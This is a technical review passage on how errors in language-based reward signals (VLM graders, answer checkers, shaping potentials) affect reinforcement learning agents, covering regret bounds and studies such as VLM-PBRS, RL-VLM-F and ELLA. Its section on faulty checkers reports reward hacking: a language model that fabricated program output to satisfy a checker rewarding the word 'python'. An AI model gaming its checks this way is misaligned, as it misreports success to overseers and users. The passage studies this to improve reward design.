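With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the bound on regret is 10. That bound is useless for a task that gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, because the total return is at most 1. To guarantee regret of at most 0.1, the grounder would have to be accurate to within 0.0005 on every step.

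One can't tighten the bound without further assumptions. In a task that never ends, suppose the agent chooses once between an activity with a true reward of 0.1 per step and another with no reward. If the grounder scores both at 0.05, it is never off by more than 0.05, yet the agent has no reason to prefer the first. Choosing the second reduces the discounted return by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

A designer can do much better by giving the score only once, when the episode ends. If the true reward also comes only at the end, the two returns differ by at most ε and the regret is at most 2ε, or 0.1 for the same grounder. In the cup example, the red cup still has the higher return if the error on the two final states is below about 0.47. However, the reward is sparse again, so the agent gets no guidance on the way to the cup.

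Both bounds concern the largest error anywhere, which nobody measures. Even the best grader that Lee and colleagues tested was off by about 17% of its scale on average, so its largest error was at least that big.

The size of a reward error can also be a poor guide to its effect on the policy. Skalse and Abate point out that the rewards εR and −εR can be arbitrarily close yet rank all policies in opposite orders. Changing the red cup's score from 0.01 to −0.01 makes the agent avoid the cup, while changing it from 1 to 100 leaves the task the same.

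The proposed remedy is a family of distances between rewards called STARC. A STARC distance is computed by putting each reward into a standard form that removes potential-based shaping and any shifting of reward between the results of an action, rescaling the two standard forms to the same size, and measuring how far apart they are. A small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, relative to the range of returns in the task.

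The cup example has only two routes, so after standardising, rewards can differ only in which route they rank higher. Any two rewards that don't rank the routes equally are then either identical or exact opposites. An orange score of 0.71 gives a reward at distance zero from the true reward, while a score of 0.73 gives one at the maximum distance. Calculating this distance requires the true reward, and a designer who had that would have little need for a grounder.

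### Why a low average error gives no such protection

Designers usually check a grounder on a fixed collection of pictures or recordings and report its average error. Suppose one of 1,000 pictures shows the agent holding the orange cup, and the grounder is off by 1 on that picture and exactly right on the others. Its average error is 0.001, but an agent trained on its scores will end every episode holding the orange cup, where the error is 1.

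Each state contributes to the average error in proportion to how often it appears in the collection, but the agent's regret depends on how often the policy visits it. If the policy visits a state 1,000 times as often as it appears in the collection, an error there counts 1,000 times as much towards regret as towards the average. A state missing from the collection contributes nothing to the average, even if the grounder would misread it. Training also moves the policy towards states with high scores, including those whose scores are too high. Fluri, Lang and colleagues conclude in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

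The most direct evidence comes from language models that learn to answer questions. A checking program or a second model scores each answer, and that score is the whole reward, so the setup has the same structure as a language-defined objective. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They began with a perfect checker and added one fault at a time, so they could track true accuracy throughout.

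*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, describes a run in which the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write code, make up an output and report that as the result, rather than just insert the word into correct solutions. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a perfect checker. When the required word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because a model can open with "Certainly!" and still do the sum correctly. A third checker accepted answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly all wrong answers, which left the model with almost nothing to learn from, but accuracy didn't collapse, since getting close is a step towards getting the right answer.

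The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy could collapse even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first. They also compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The two-sided checker made more errors, but training with it only levelled off, while training with the one-sided checker collapsed.

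A judge's average accuracy matters, but higher accuracy doesn't always improve training much. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the model worse than before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. They also cite a checker that was far more accurate than its rival on fixed data but raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points. A false positive in the objective becomes dangerous when the agent can find it and produce it at will, which doesn't always happen. In another study they cite, incomplete software tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 training steps.

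### Errors that the agent cannot aim for

Some errors strike at random, so there is no particular behaviour that brings them about. Suppose the grounder accepts a correct outcome with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and a wrong one with probability FPR (the false-positive rate), whatever the outcome looks like. If r is 1 for a correct outcome and 0 for a wrong one, the average score is

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × r.

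This is the true reward multiplied by J = TPR − FPR, plus a constant. When J is positive and the agent makes only one decision, neither the scaling nor the constant changes the best policy.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how a language model learns from such a checker. Let p be the probability that the model gives a wrong answer. In their simplified model of training, p changes at the rate

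dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With J above zero, p falls to zero however noisy the checker is, and the noise affects only the speed. They estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5 as with a perfect checker. At J = 0 the model learns nothing, and below zero it learns to be wrong. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs and found the same change of direction at J = 0.

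This is an exception to the claim that an error in the objective gives the agent a wrong goal. Even a large random error can leave the goal unchanged and only slow learning, as a wrong potential does. Gupta and Joshi report that one model scored 72% on a mathematics test after researchers flipped the verdicts on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with clean verdicts. But another model collapsed when 30% of verdicts were flipped, even though J was still 0.4, so the theory is incomplete. When training has a fixed budget, slower learning also leaves the agent with a worse policy.

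The exception has limited value for a grounder that reads instructions. In the cup example, discounting moves the boundary, so the orange path can return more than the red path even when J is positive. If the grounder accepts the red cup 80% of the time and the orange cup 75% of the time, J is 0.05, but the orange path returns 0.675 and the red path returns 0.648. More importantly, misgroundings are rarely random. A model that confuses orange with red does so whenever it sees an orange cup, and the agent can pick up an orange cup every time.

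### Errors that slow learning down or speed it up

So far the question has been which policy is best. An agent may also fail to reach the best policy, and an error can affect that too. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied this for policy gradient, a family of algorithms that raise the probability of well-rewarded actions directly instead of first estimating values. They considered a single choice among a finite number of outputs. In the simplest version, an output's *logit*, the number that determines its probability, grows at the rate

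π(y) × [r(y) − V̂],

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) its reward and V̂ the current average reward. An output therefore gains ground if its reward is above average, and it gains faster the more probable it already is.

This can lead the agent to favor mediocre outputs. In their simulations, the best output was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. Suppose the initial probabilities are 1% for the best, 30% for the mediocre and 69% for the rest, so the average value is −0.44. The logit of the best output then grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144, while the logit of the mediocre one grows at 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.372, about 26 times as fast. The policy concentrates on the mediocre output and moves away from it very slowly, because the logits change more slowly when one output has nearly all the probability.

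An error in the reward can prevent this. If the reward wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1, the average reward drops to −0.98, the mediocre output becomes less likely, and the policy moves directly toward the best one. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved grows without limit as the initial probability of the best output shrinks. For a robot, the mediocre output might be nudging the red cup without lifting it. A grounder that gives no credit for the nudge would be making an error that helps the robot learn to lift the cup.

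They identified two kinds of harmful error. The familiar kind gives a bad output a higher reward than the best one, as with the orange cup. The other gives a bad output a reward above the current average but below that of the best output. This leaves the best policy unchanged, but training can stall at the bad output if the agent is initially more likely to produce it than the best one, so the error may mainly delay learning. Shang and colleagues add that the policy may never reach the best output if the model represents the two outputs so that raising the probability of one lowers that of the other.

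Two kinds of error make little difference. One is a wrong reward below the initial average, because an output with such a reward generally doesn't gain probability. The exception is when the output is in fact the best one. The other is a wrong reward for an output that the agent hardly ever produces at first. This second guarantee holds only if the output's initial probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so an error that is rare enough for a short run may be too common for a long one. The guarantee therefore need not conflict with the collapses that Egashira and colleagues saw from a low initial error rate.

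The theory assumes a simple kind of policy, exact gradients and a single input, but two sets of experiments with real language models partly support it. In the first, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models (models trained to predict which answers people prefer), and treated another reward model's scores as the true reward. They compared the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy with one that ignores errors below the average reward. The new measure was usually better at predicting which reward model would yield the most improvement, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

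In the second, they asked a language model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at first, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for satisfying both could lead it to learn both. In other cases, partial credit worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed. Whether a given error helps depends on what the agent already tends to do, so examining the grounder alone is not enough to tell.

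### When the grounder rejects correct behaviour

False negatives in the objective usually do less harm than false positives. If the grounder scores the red cup at 0.1 and the orange cup at 0, red is still the best policy. If it scores both at 0, the agent has no goal and learns nothing. The grounder may also recognise some correct outcomes and miss others. If it accepts the red cup only when the agent arrives by a route of four steps instead of three, the agent will learn the longer route. Its true return will be 0.729 and its regret 0.081, a tenth of the regret from choosing the orange cup.

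Egashira and colleagues saw language models adapt in this way. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common way of formatting formulas, the model stopped using that format and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which the checker rejected correct answers in English and the model started answering in Chinese. Its answers were still correct, but an English-speaking user would hardly count that as success.

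Natural false negatives also impair training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) explains that rigid answer-matching in mathematics marks many valid answers wrong, depriving the model of useful feedback. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, repairing such errors raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

It is less certain whether false positives do more harm than false negatives at equal rates. In the coding experiments by Rad and colleagues, with J fixed at 0.3, a checker that mostly rejected correct programs led to a final score of 16.0 and one that mostly accepted wrong programs to 14.6, against 20.8 with clean verdicts. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also varied both rates in training on code. The best reward was 0.896 with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, and 0.878 with the rates exchanged. The paper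 cautions that such differences don't establish a general preference, and the runs shared a single random seed. Both experiments used random errors, whereas the case for fearing false positives more rests mainly on errors that the agent can seek out.

The table lists the consequences of a misreading for both uses of language. The shaping row assumes a correct base reward and a potential-based signal whose potential is zero at the end of the episode.

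| Role of language | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping signal | The agent heads for the orange cup until the true reward corrects its estimates. Red remains the best policy, but the delay can outlast the training budget. | The agent avoids the right route and so gathers little evidence against the error. Red remains the best policy, but the delay can be longer than with a false positive. |
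| Language-defined objective | The orange cup becomes the goal if its discounted score exceeds that of the red cup. The regret recurs in every episode, and more training does not remove it. | If the grounder rejects every correct outcome, the agent has nothing to learn from. If it rejects only some, the agent learns the ones it accepts, possibly by a detour. |

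## A direct comparison: one vision-language model used for shaping and as reward

Testing these predictions requires two agents that learn from the same imperfect grounder, one using its scores for shaping and the other using them as reward. Müller and Kudenko came close to this in their 2026 paper on small VLMs. Their shaping method, VLM-PBRS (PBRS stands for potential-based reward shaping), adapts an earlier method, RL-VLM-F, which uses a learned score directly as the agent's reward. They ran both methods on seven simulated robot tasks, with the same VLM and prompt for each task.

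### From pairs of pictures to a potential

In VLM-PBRS, the agent first explores for 10,000 steps without guidance while the program saves camera images. Every 4,000 steps after that, the program draws 20 random pairs of saved images and sends each pair to the VLM with a short description of the goal, such as "Open the microwave door." The VLM must describe what the images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal, then finish with 0 if the first image is closer to the goal, 1 if the second is, or −1 if there is no difference. The program ignores pairs labelled −1.

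A small network then learns to give each image a score r that agrees with the labels. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores, in which the probability that image A beats image B is

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1.1 gives 75%. Training adjusts the scores to make the VLM's labels as probable as possible.

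These scores can be any size, so the program passes them through the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. The potential is

Φ(s) = 0.9 × σ(r(s)),

and Φ = 0 in terminal states. The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this helps. When reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent receives the goal reward minus the potential of the state it has just left. With a maximum potential of 0.9, that last step always earns at least 0.1. If the potential could reach 1.2, the step might earn −0.2, and an agent whose estimates started at zero would at first learn to avoid the goal.

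After each round of labelling, the network trains on the new labels. The program then recomputes the shaping reward of every stored step from the new potential, so replay does not mix old and new potentials.

Contradictory labels mostly make the signal weaker. If the VLM picks the better of two images in 75% of comparisons, their scores settle about 1.1 apart, and two states near the middle of the range have potentials that differ by about 0.24. If the VLM is right only 55% of the time, the potentials differ by about 0.045. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, proved that the two scores converge as the labels for a pair approach an even split. A grounder that guesses at random therefore gives almost no guidance, but one that makes the same mistake every time produces a potential that strongly favours the wrong states.

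### The method that uses the score as reward

In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a scoring network from VLM comparisons in much the same way, but gave the agent the score itself at every step. They intended the method for tasks with no other reward, so the score is a language-defined objective. On six of their seven tasks, all except cloth folding, the method matched or beat an agent whose comparison labels came from the benchmark's own reward function.

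They labelled the pairs more carefully than Müller and Kudenko did. They queried a large commercial model twice for each pair, first for a free-form comparison of the images and then for a label based on that comparison. With a single query instead, the success rate fell on three of four tasks. In the Meta-World tasks, they also made the robot transparent so that the images showed only the object it was meant to move.

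Müller and Kudenko used a single query for both methods and much smaller open models, with the robot in view. This design is right for comparing two uses of the same labels, but it is a less faithful test of RL-VLM-F. In earlier work, RL-VLM-F had been used successfully to open a Meta-World drawer, whereas in Müller and Kudenko's comparison the small VLM's labels for a drawer task were no better than chance.

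### Tasks, agents and the measure

In four of the seven tasks, a robot arm presses a button or opens a window, a drawer or a door. These tasks come from Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The other three come from Franka Kitchen, where a robot arm opens a microwave, turns an oven knob or flips a light switch among many irrelevant objects. All agents learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous movements, and received the positions of the robot and objects as numbers. Only the VLM and the scoring network used images.

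Müller and Kudenko compared agents with four kinds of reward:

- the sparse reward alone;
- a dense reward written by people, using exact distances between the gripper, the object and its goal position;
- the sparse reward plus the learned score, labelled RL-VLM-F;
- the sparse reward plus potential-based shaping from the learned score (VLM-PBRS).

Each agent trained for a million steps, and each result is an average over five runs. The sparse reward is 1 for every step the object is in its goal position. Episodes always last 500 steps in Meta-World and 280 in Franka Kitchen, so an agent that finishes early and holds the object in place earns more.

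The measure is the discounted return from the sparse reward alone, whatever reward the agent was trained on. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that opens the door at step 50 and keeps it open has a return of about 60, while one that does so at step 100 has a return of about 36. A success rate would not distinguish them, because both solve the task.

The direct-reward agent, labelled RL-VLM-F, also received the sparse reward, which Müller and Kudenko added to make the comparison fair. No agent in the study had language as its only reward. RL-VLM-F received the language signal as a plain bonus on top of a correct base reward, which gave it considerable protection against scoring errors. Suppose the network scores the starting position h and every other state l, including the open door, and the agent needs 50 steps to open the door. Staying put earns h per step, while opening the door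 earns l per step, plus 1 per step once the door is open. Over a 500-step episode, staying put has the higher discounted return only if h exceeds l by more than about 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the sparse reward, staying put would have the higher return whenever h exceeded l.

The score can also add much more reward when used directly than when used for shaping. In VLM-PBRS, moving from the worst state to the best one raises the potential by less than 0.9. The direct-reward agent can collect up to 1 at every step, or about 99 over an episode after discounting. At half that weight, no score between 0 and 1 could make staying put the best choice in the door example. Müller and Kudenko did not test smaller weights, so some of the harm they found may come from the size of the bonus rather than its form.

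### How accurate the labels were

To measure label accuracy, Müller and Kudenko took 100 images per task from recordings of expert policies and gave the VLM every pair in both orders, making 10,000 comparisons. The correct answer was the image in which the object was closer to its goal position or, if the object had not moved between the two, the image in which the gripper was closer to the object. A VLM that always chose the first image, or always the second, would be right 49.5% of the time rather than 50%, because 100 of the comparisons pair an image with itself.

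Accuracy ranged from 47.7% on the drawer to 75.3% on the microwave. Ovis2, a model with 16 billion parameters, produced the Meta-World labels, and an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL produced the kitchen labels. VLMs can do much better on other material. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models which of two situations in a simulated household or science task was further along, and the models were right in 80% to 98% of cases. But those tasks were designed for language agents, and the researchers had removed near-ties from the household set.

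Ovis2 also had a strong bias towards the second image. It chose that image in 81% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the task, although each image appeared equally often in both positions. Training pairs come in random order, so this bias favours the better and the worse image equally often and cancels out.

The published counts for the window task show how much useful information can remain when a model nearly always gives the same answer. Ovis2 chose the first image only 639 times and gave about 5,470 correct labels, an overall accuracy of 54.7%. Answering "second" every time would have given 4,950. Each correct "first" adds one to that baseline and each wrong "first" subtracts one, so about 580 of the 639 "first" answers, or roughly nine in ten, must have been correct. For the button, the figure is about three in four. On the drawer and the door, the model's "first" answers were wrong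 more often than right, so those labels were slightly misleading.

The test images came from experts, while the training images came from the agent's own behaviour. An agent that has not yet learned the task spends much of its time in situations an expert never enters, so the accuracy figures do not cover them.

### Where direct use interfered with learning

The table sets the accuracy of the labels beside the results that Müller and Kudenko describe.

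| Task | Label accuracy | Second image chosen | Score as direct reward | Score as shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 59.4% | 81% | Interfered with learning | Better than sparse reward and faster than the human-written dense reward |
| Window | 54.7% | 94% | Better than sparse reward, similar to shaping | Better than sparse reward |
| Drawer | 47.7% | 93% | Below sparse reward | Slightly better than sparse reward |
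| Door | 48.5% | 89% | Below sparse reward | Slightly better than sparse reward |
| Microwave | 75.3% | 40% | Better than sparse reward, similar to shaping | Better than sparse reward |
| Oven knob | 70.2% | 41% | Interfered with learning | Better than sparse reward |
| Light switch | 60.4% | 56% | Interfered with learning | Better than sparse reward |

The shaped agent did at least as well as the sparse-reward agent on every task, including the two where the labels were no better than chance. The direct-reward agent had trouble on five of the seven tasks. Since the shaped and direct-reward agents learned from the same kind of labels, this supports the claim that misgrounding does less harm in a shaping signal than in the reward itself.

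Label accuracy does not explain where direct use failed. Direct use worked on the window, where the labels were 54.7% accurate, but interfered with learning on the oven knob, where they were 70.2% accurate. This would make sense if the harm depends on which states the network overrates and whether the agent can reach them, as it did for the language models that Egashira and colleagues trained with faulty checkers. Label accuracy also doesn't explain how fast the shaped agent learned. All its runs on the button and the window came close to the best policy within 200,000 steps, but it learned more slowly and less reliably in the kitchen, where the labels were more accurate. Müller and Kudenko attribute this to the kitchen's more complex movements and observations.

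They also conclude that labelling errors can lead the direct-reward agent to converge to a worse policy. That is plausible, but a low return after a million steps does not establish it. The agent may have had the right goal but learned slowly, particularly since an error would have to be large to outweigh the sparse reward in a case like the door example. One could separate these explanations by freezing the scoring network and checking whether the learned policy earns more of the combined reward than a policy that solves the task. If it does, the bonus has changed which policy is best, whereas if it earns less, the agent has failed to find the better policy.

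The sparse-reward baseline is uncertain because a run that reached the goal by chance soon learned the best policy, while many others never reached it and earned zero. With five runs, one lucky run with a return of 60 raises the average by 12. The small advantage of shaping on the drawer and the door could easily be due to such luck. It is safer to conclude that the poor labels did no visible damage than that they helped.

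### Labels that are wrong every time

To isolate the effect of accuracy, Müller and Kudenko replaced the VLM on the door task with an *oracle*, a program that uses the true distances to label every pair correctly. They had it reverse a fixed share of its labels at random, so at an accuracy of 0.8 it reversed one label in five. They trained 20 agents at each level of accuracy.

More accurate labels led to faster learning. At an accuracy of 0, the oracle always preferred the image further from the goal, so the potential pointed the agents away from the door, but they still learned to open it. This is the paper's clearest evidence for the central prediction about shaping, because the base reward determined what the agents eventually learned even when the grounder was as wrong as it could be.

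The paper's findings on the effect of low accuracy are harder to interpret. It reports that agents with an accuracy below 0.5 tended to do worse than the sparse-reward agents early in training, but also that *all* the shaped agents outperformed the sparse-reward agents. The accompanying figure plots average return during training, and both statements can be true if the curves cross. Misleading labels would delay the first successes, but more of the shaped agents would eventually find the door, while the runs that never found it would keep the sparse-reward average low. On this reading, the paper's third statement, that gains in efficiency begin at an accuracy of 0.6, has to refer to the speed of learning and not to the final result.

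Oddly, reversed labels do better than none. Müller and Kudenko suggest that shaping may improve exploration even when it points the wrong way, and the form of their potential offers a possible reason. The potential is positive in every non-terminal state, so an agent that stays where it is receives γΦ(s) − Φ(s), a loss of up to 0.009 per step. This small penalty could keep the agent moving regardless of the labels. Zhao and colleagues describe the same penalty in their own progress signal, where it mildly discourages steps that achieve nothing.

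The amount of experience stored for replay offers another explanation. The shaped agents stored their latest 200,000 steps, while the sparse-reward agents stored up to a million. After 200,000 steps, a recent success makes up a larger share of the smaller store, so the agent learns from it more often. This could explain a later advantage over the sparse-reward agents on the door, but not the rapid early learning on the button and the window, because both stores hold the agent's full history for the first 200,000 steps. The comparison between shaping and direct reward is unaffected, since both used the smaller store.

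The errors in this test also differ from typical misgrounding. At intermediate levels of accuracy, the oracle's mistakes are random, so they mainly reduce the differences between scores. At an accuracy of 0, it reverses every label. A model that mistakes orange for red falls between these cases, because it is right about most states and consistently wrong about a few. Müller and Kudenko also did not train a direct-reward agent on the oracle's labels. Doing so at an accuracy of 0, with and without the sparse reward, would have tested the other half of the claim under equally controlled conditions.

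### The same comparison in other settings

Müller and Kudenko tested their own method, in simulation only, on tasks that an expert completes within 50 steps. Two other groups have compared using a learned score as a difference between states with using it less carefully, but neither comparison is as clean.

Lin and colleagues had language models rank text descriptions of states in three grid worlds and three simulated control tasks. They trained a scoring network on the rankings, then gave one agent the score itself and another the change in score from one state to the next. With five runs per condition, the agent given the change in score usually did better. With the two weakest language models, however, the agent given the score itself did better in some of the control tasks. The researchers blame the prompt they used for a hopping robot task. It asked the models to compare speeds, and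 the weaker models then encouraged the robot to move faster when it only needed to move forward without falling.

Their method is closer to a language-defined objective than to shaping, even though it uses differences as shaping does, because the agent received no base reward. An exact potential-based signal on its own would give every policy the same return. Their reward defines a task only because it omits the discount factor and does not set the final score to zero. A wrong ranking can therefore change the goal, as it may have done for the hopping robot.

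Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, worked with real robots. They trained a VLM to estimate how far a task had progressed, from 0 to 1, and used the estimate as a potential. In tests on three tasks, the average success rate was 85.0% with potential-based shaping and 41.3% without it. The obvious alternative is to pay the agent for each increase in progress, Φ(s') − Φ(s), which differs from the potential-based form only by the missing γ. Over an endless episode, those payments add up to

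−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

The bracket contains the progress at every later step, so the agent gains by staying in a state where the task looks nearly finished. Tan and colleagues report that without the potential-based form, their robots reached a state that was good enough and stopped there.

Even the successful version lacked an independent base reward. To avoid having a person watch the robot, Tan and colleagues counted the task as complete when the same VLM estimated progress of at least 0.95. If that estimate was wrong, the robot would still receive the full reward for success, and shaping would leave the error in place. They normally adapted the VLM to each new task with one human demonstration. Without this step, the average success rate fell from 85.0% to 63.2%, which they attribute to wrong rewards in unfamiliar situations. With a correct base reward, that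 loss would in theory reflect slower learning. Here some of it may come from a wrong goal, because the VLM provided both the shaping signal and the test for success.

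## Experiments with language bonuses that may change the task

Many researchers call any reward added to help an agent learn "shaping", whether or not it has the potential-based form. A plain bonus computed from a grounder's score is not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged, even when the base reward is correct.

Suppose the agent in the cup example receives a bonus of 0.9 for stepping to b1, and the program deducts nothing when the agent leaves b1. The bonus arrives on the first step, so it is not discounted. The orange path now returns 0.9, and the red path still returns 0.81. The best policy fetches the orange cup and loses 0.81 in true return every episode, although the true reward for the red cup is still in place. A bonus below 0.81 would have kept the red cup as the best choice. A plain bonus can act like a shaping signal or like a wrong objective, depending on its size.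 The earlier table of errors leaves out this case.

A much smaller bonus is enough if the agent can collect it repeatedly. If the agent could step back from b1 to the start, it could earn a bonus b on every second step, for a return of

b(1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = b/0.19 ≈ 5.3b.

With b = 0.16 this comes to 0.84, so the agent would do best to go back and forth for ever.

### Potentials computed from the agent's history

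Between 2019 and 2021, three methods for turning instructions into extra rewards tried to avoid this problem. The models they used to ground the instructions are now outdated, but the ways they added the reward are still instructive.

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, built a grounder called LEARN for Montezuma's Revenge. LEARN estimates the probability that the agent's actions are related to the instruction. Its inputs are the instruction and the share of time steps the agent has spent on each action so far, such as 40% "left" and 10% "jump"; it does not use the screen. The team trained it on 6,870 descriptions that paid workers wrote for three-second clips of human play.

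The potential φ is the probability of "related" minus the probability of "unrelated", so it lies between −1 and 1. At step t, the agent receives γφ(f_t) − φ(f_{t−1}) in addition to the game's reward, where f_t denotes the action shares at that step.

The original theorem does not cover potentials based on past actions. Goyal and colleagues therefore define an extended game in which each state also records how often the agent has taken each action. The record affects neither the game's rewards nor what happens next, so a policy that was best in the original game is still best in the extended one. In the extended game, the potential depends only on the state, so the theorem applies. In their proof, Goyal and colleagues do not discuss the last step of an episode, where Grześ's rule requires a potential of zero. Without that rule, an agent that dies after pressing the right keys could keep some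 of the reward for pressing them.

The team tested 15 short tasks, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal position. Language significantly sped up learning on 11 tasks and slowed it on one. Over 500,000 time steps, agents with the language signal completed an average of 1,529 episodes, compared with 903 without it. On the task where learning slowed, LEARN had linked the words to the wrong actions. For "go down the rope and to the bottom", its score rose more with moves left and right than with moves down. But the final policy was not significantly worse on this or any other task, as one would expect if a misgrounded potential only slows learning.

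On one task, the agents also did better than the baseline after the team added random noise to the potential. This is a mild test, because misgroundings are rarely random.

*PixL2R* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2020) replaced the action counts with video of a simulated robot from three cameras. Its network learned to score a complete recording 1 if it matched the instruction and −1 if it did not. For a recording cut off halfway, the targets were 0.5 and −0.5, so the score stays near zero until the robot has done enough to judge. The score for the episode so far serves as the potential, which is allowed as long as the potential is zero at the end of the episode.

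A network can learn to check whether the object named in the instruction is on the table without checking whether the robot is using it. To prevent this, Goyal and colleagues also included negative examples that paired recordings with instructions for a different object in the same scene. A grounder needs such examples to tell a red cup from an orange one. The team reports significantly faster learning with both sparse and hand-written dense rewards.

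### Bonuses too small to outweigh success

*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) gives bonuses directly but limits their size. The agent is given a long instruction, such as "put the red ball next to the blue box", in a grid world called BabyAI. One classifier detects when the agent has completed a short instruction, such as "go to the red ball". A second classifier, which learns from the agent's behavior in successful episodes, predicts whether that short instruction helps with the long one. If both results are positive, the agent receives a bonus λ.

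Each short instruction earns a bonus only once per episode, so the agent cannot collect more by repeating it. If the agent completes the long instruction, the program subtracts all the bonuses on the last step, scaled up to offset the discounting, as PBIM does. A successful episode then has the same return as it would without bonuses, and a quick success still has a higher return than a slow one.

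After a failed episode, the agent keeps its bonuses. Mirchandani and colleagues considered taking these back too, which would also have preserved the best policy. But an agent that nearly always fails would then have a return of zero almost every time, and the bonuses might no longer help it learn. Letting the agent keep them creates a different danger, that a failure with many bonuses could be worth more than a success. To rule this out, they require

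λ < γᴴr_H / n,

where H is the maximum number of steps, r_H is the reward for succeeding on the last possible step, and n is the number of short instructions.

Multiplying both sides by n gives nλ < γᴴr_H. Each of the n instructions adds a bonus of λ at most once, so a failed episode can return at most nλ. The right side is the return from the slowest possible success, so every success has a higher return than any failure.

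This argument holds even if the classifiers are inaccurate. If they wrongly reward every short instruction, the bonuses still total at most nλ, and if they miss everything, the bonuses total zero. The environment decides whether the agent has completed the long instruction, and the program subtracts every bonus it gave, including those given by mistake. In the cup example, with three steps and one possible bonus, the limit is 0.9³ = 0.729. Any permitted bonus at b1 leaves the orange path below the 0.81 available from the red one.

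The proof assumes that each policy's outcome is certain, so the bound can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose one route to the red cup succeeds 60% of the time and earns no reward when it fails. Another succeeds 50% of the time and earns a bonus worth 0.3 when it fails. If success is worth 0.81, the first route is worth 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.486 on average, and the second is worth 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.555. The agent prefers the less reliable route, even though the bonus is well within the limit. This matters more for a real gripper than for a grid world, where moves have predictable results.

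The bound also makes the signal very weak. In one BabyAI task with 36 short instructions, episodes lasted up to 128 steps and γ was 0.99. The reward fell from 20 for an immediate success to 2 for a success on the last step. The limit on λ is therefore 0.99¹²⁸ × 2/36, or about 0.015, roughly 1,300 times smaller than the reward for an immediate success.

A designer who knows more about the task can use larger bonuses. If the best policy never needed more than 40 steps and only five short instructions applied in any room, the limit in this task would rise to about 1.9. Mirchandani and colleagues used assumptions of this kind and found that the larger bonuses could speed up learning, though the guarantee then depends on the assumptions being right.

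ELLA learned faster than both LEARN and an agent with no language signal on most of the six tasks tested, with three runs for each. It brought no gain on a task where the short instructions were about as hard as the long ones, and only a small gain on a task with more than 1.5 million possible instructions.

They also reduced the training data for the classifier that detects completed instructions. With 2,000 examples instead of 15,000, the agent learned as well as before, but with 500 it did worse. With 100 examples, the classifier was right only 66% of the time, and learning broke down. Keeping λ within the bound would preserve the best policy but would not ensure that an agent with such a poor signal finds it.

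### Language rewards that held agents back

In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) suspected that language rewards had looked good partly because researchers compared them with weak agents. They used a stronger baseline, an agent trained with PPO (a standard policy-gradient algorithm) and RND (an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar states). The agents had to get through three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge.

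One grounder was a classifier trained on the clips Goyal's team collected for LEARN. The others were simulations that compared the agent's movements with the correct ones, so the researchers could introduce one fault at a time. The table gives averages over the three rooms, with ten runs in each.

| Language reward added to the baseline | Area under the learning curve | Runs that solved the room |
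|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0.069 | 16.7% |
| Simulated, full matches only | 0.608 | 100% |
| Simulated, half reward for partial matches | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Simulated, partial matches in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Rewarding partial matches, which meet some but not all of an instruction's requirements, slowed learning severely, and ignoring the order of the instructions was worse. In one room, the agent kept heading for the door to fulfil the last instruction without the key needed to open it. The exploration bonus did not stop this behavior.

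The results varied by room. In the easiest room, the flawless simulated grounder more than doubled the baseline's score, from 0.201 to 0.433, and partial matches made no significant difference. In the room with the key, even the flawless grounder slowed learning slightly, because following the instructions took the agent down a ladder, while the baseline agent had found a shortcut by jumping straight to a rope.

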